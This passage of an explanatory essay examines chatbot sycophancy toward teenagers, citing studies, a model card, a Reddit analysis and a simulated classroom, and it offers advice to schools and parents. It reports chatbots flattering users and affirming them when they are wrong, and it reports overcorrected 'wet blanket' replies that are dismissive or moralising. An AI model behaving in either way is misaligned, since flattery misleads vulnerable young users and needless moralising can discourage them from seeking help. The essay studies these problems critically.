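Most of these measures concern content or time, so a parent could turn on every control OpenAI offers and the chatbot might still tell the girl that leaving Ella out was fair. Common Sense Media's *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them.

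Cost is not a good reason to skip testing chatbots for flattery on teen accounts. Parikh's test costs about a dollar per model. A test based on quarrels would cost more to set up, but a company could reuse it for every new release.

### The trouble with a chatbot that disagrees

A chatbot trained to push back may do so at the wrong moment. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that as sycophancy fell, there was a slight increase in "wet blanket" replies, Anthropic's term for replies that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Such a reply is irritating for an adult with a business plan, but a 12-year-old who gets one after admitting that her classmates mock her may decide not to tell anyone else.

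Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They found that people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirming replies for emotional support, and argue that removing sycophancy entirely may be a mistake.

Their evidence shows that some people value affirmation, but not that unwarranted praise helps them. Much of these users' comfort may have come from having their feelings acknowledged. One user in the same study said that ChatGPT kept telling some people they were right, so they drifted away from friends who were trying to help. A sensible rule would be for chatbots to acknowledge distress every time and contradict the user when a belief or plan could do harm, though a chatbot must still judge the potential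 for harm from a few typed lines.

The other risk is that users leave. Associated Press' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* notes that engineers' attempts to fix sycophancy could make chatbots less commercially viable. Adults in experiments tended to prefer the flattering chatbot, though far from unanimously.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot flatters users in 20% of conversations about quarrels and its developer halves that to 10%. If a quarter of its young users then switch to a companion app that flatters in 50% of such conversations, the average across the whole group is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%, or 20%. That is the same as before, and those who switched would hear far more flattery. Nobody knows how many teenagers would leave, but the example suggests that one company acting alone may achieve little, which is an argument for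 rules that apply to every company.

Teenagers can also avoid a chatbot's stricter settings without switching to another chatbot. ChatGPT's Study mode gives hints instead of answers, and parents can make new chats start in it at certain hours. Common Sense Media's testers deleted the word "@study" from the message box, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. A teenager could just as easily avoid a mode that questioned her side of a quarrel if she could turn it off the same way.

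### Advice to schools and parents

When the *Science* study on flattery appeared, its researchers suggested three things that schools could do. Sparks (2026), in *AI Chatbots Tend Toward Flattery. Why That's Bad for Students*, lists them:

- teach students to recognise confirmation bias, the habit of favouring whatever supports what one already thinks
- discuss when not to use AI for social or moral decisions
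- teach students to ask the chatbot for the other person's perspective

Asking for the other person's perspective is the most specific of these, and there are reasons to expect it to help. Flattering chatbots rarely mentioned the other person in the experiments with adults, and children got better at understanding other minds when teachers asked them what characters were thinking. But nobody seems to have tested whether students who learn to ask for it handle quarrels any better.

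The advice also has limits. The chatbot's version of Ella's view is a guess based on what the girl has told it, and she might mistake it for what Ella thinks. She would do better to use it to prepare for asking Ella. A child who badly wants to hear that she was right is the least likely to ask for the other side, so an adult may have to prompt her. A parent could ask, "What did it say Ella would think? Have you asked her?"

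The studies of how users word their prompts suggest further advice, although they tested models, not young people. Dubois and colleagues and Parikh both found that models agree more after the user states a view or a decision, so asking before stating one should help. Their findings on tone seem to conflict, since Dubois and colleagues found more sycophancy when users sounded certain, whereas Parikh found more agreement with "maybe?" than with "right?". This may be because the claim that Luna might be the better name is weaker than the claim that it is, and so easier to agree with. It would be premature to teach children to sound less sure until researchers resolve this.

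Noshin and colleagues report that Reddit users also spot flattery by asking the same thing in different ways to see whether the answer changes, comparing several chatbots, or pretending to be somebody else. The girl would probably learn more by pretending to be Ella than by comparing chatbots, since several of them may flatter her in the same way.

Teachers can also make the chatbots they use in class less flattering. The University of Virginia's *The Sycophancy Problem* recommends that teachers who build custom chatbots for their classes give the chatbots detailed instructions, because off-the-shelf models tend to flatter students instead of challenging them. That helps with schoolwork, but the girl will probably ask about Ella at home, on an ordinary account without those instructions.

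Noticing flattery may not be enough to resist it. Warnings made adults slightly more sceptical of a flattering chatbot without clearly reducing its influence on them. A series of lessons could do more than an on-screen warning, particularly if students practise asking for the other side until it becomes a habit. Schools could test this by giving the lessons to some classes a term earlier than others and comparing how the two groups handle real disagreements.

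### A simulated classroom

Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulate a whole class of 20 students. Each student is a software agent with scores between 0 and 1 for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. The agents chat, quarrel and run into everyday troubles at random. When an agent's stress is high, it confides in a classmate, keeps the worry to itself or consults a chatbot. The chatbot answers in one of six styles, and another language model reads the exchange and updates the agent's scores.

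Tamai and Dan ran ten such classrooms for 50 simulated days with each chatbot style, and again with no chatbot. In all ten, agents with an affirming chatbot ended up less self-reliant and more dependent on AI than agents without a chatbot. Chatbots that listened, blamed, incited or redirected agents to reality left them more stressed and less happy, and more agents stopped attending school. A chatbot that focused on solutions made no consistent difference.

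These results follow partly from the rules of the simulation. An agent becomes more self-reliant whenever it confides in a classmate, makes up after a quarrel or even keeps a worry to itself. Only a conversation with the chatbot can make it less self-reliant, so a classroom without a chatbot can never lose self-reliance. Every attempt to make up with a classmate succeeds, and an agent whose happiness is at zero at the end of a day never returns to school. The poor results for the chatbot that redirected agents to reality are no reason to think that real pupils need flattery.

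Tamai and Dan say that their numbers do not measure effects on people. The simulation is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter. When each consultation had its full effect, the affirming chatbot slightly reduced stress. When Tamai and Dan scaled that effect down, the chatbot increased stress, because it gave less relief than the talk with a friend it had replaced. So the result depends on how often a chatbot replaces such a talk and how much the talk would have helped, and researchers could ask real pupils about both.
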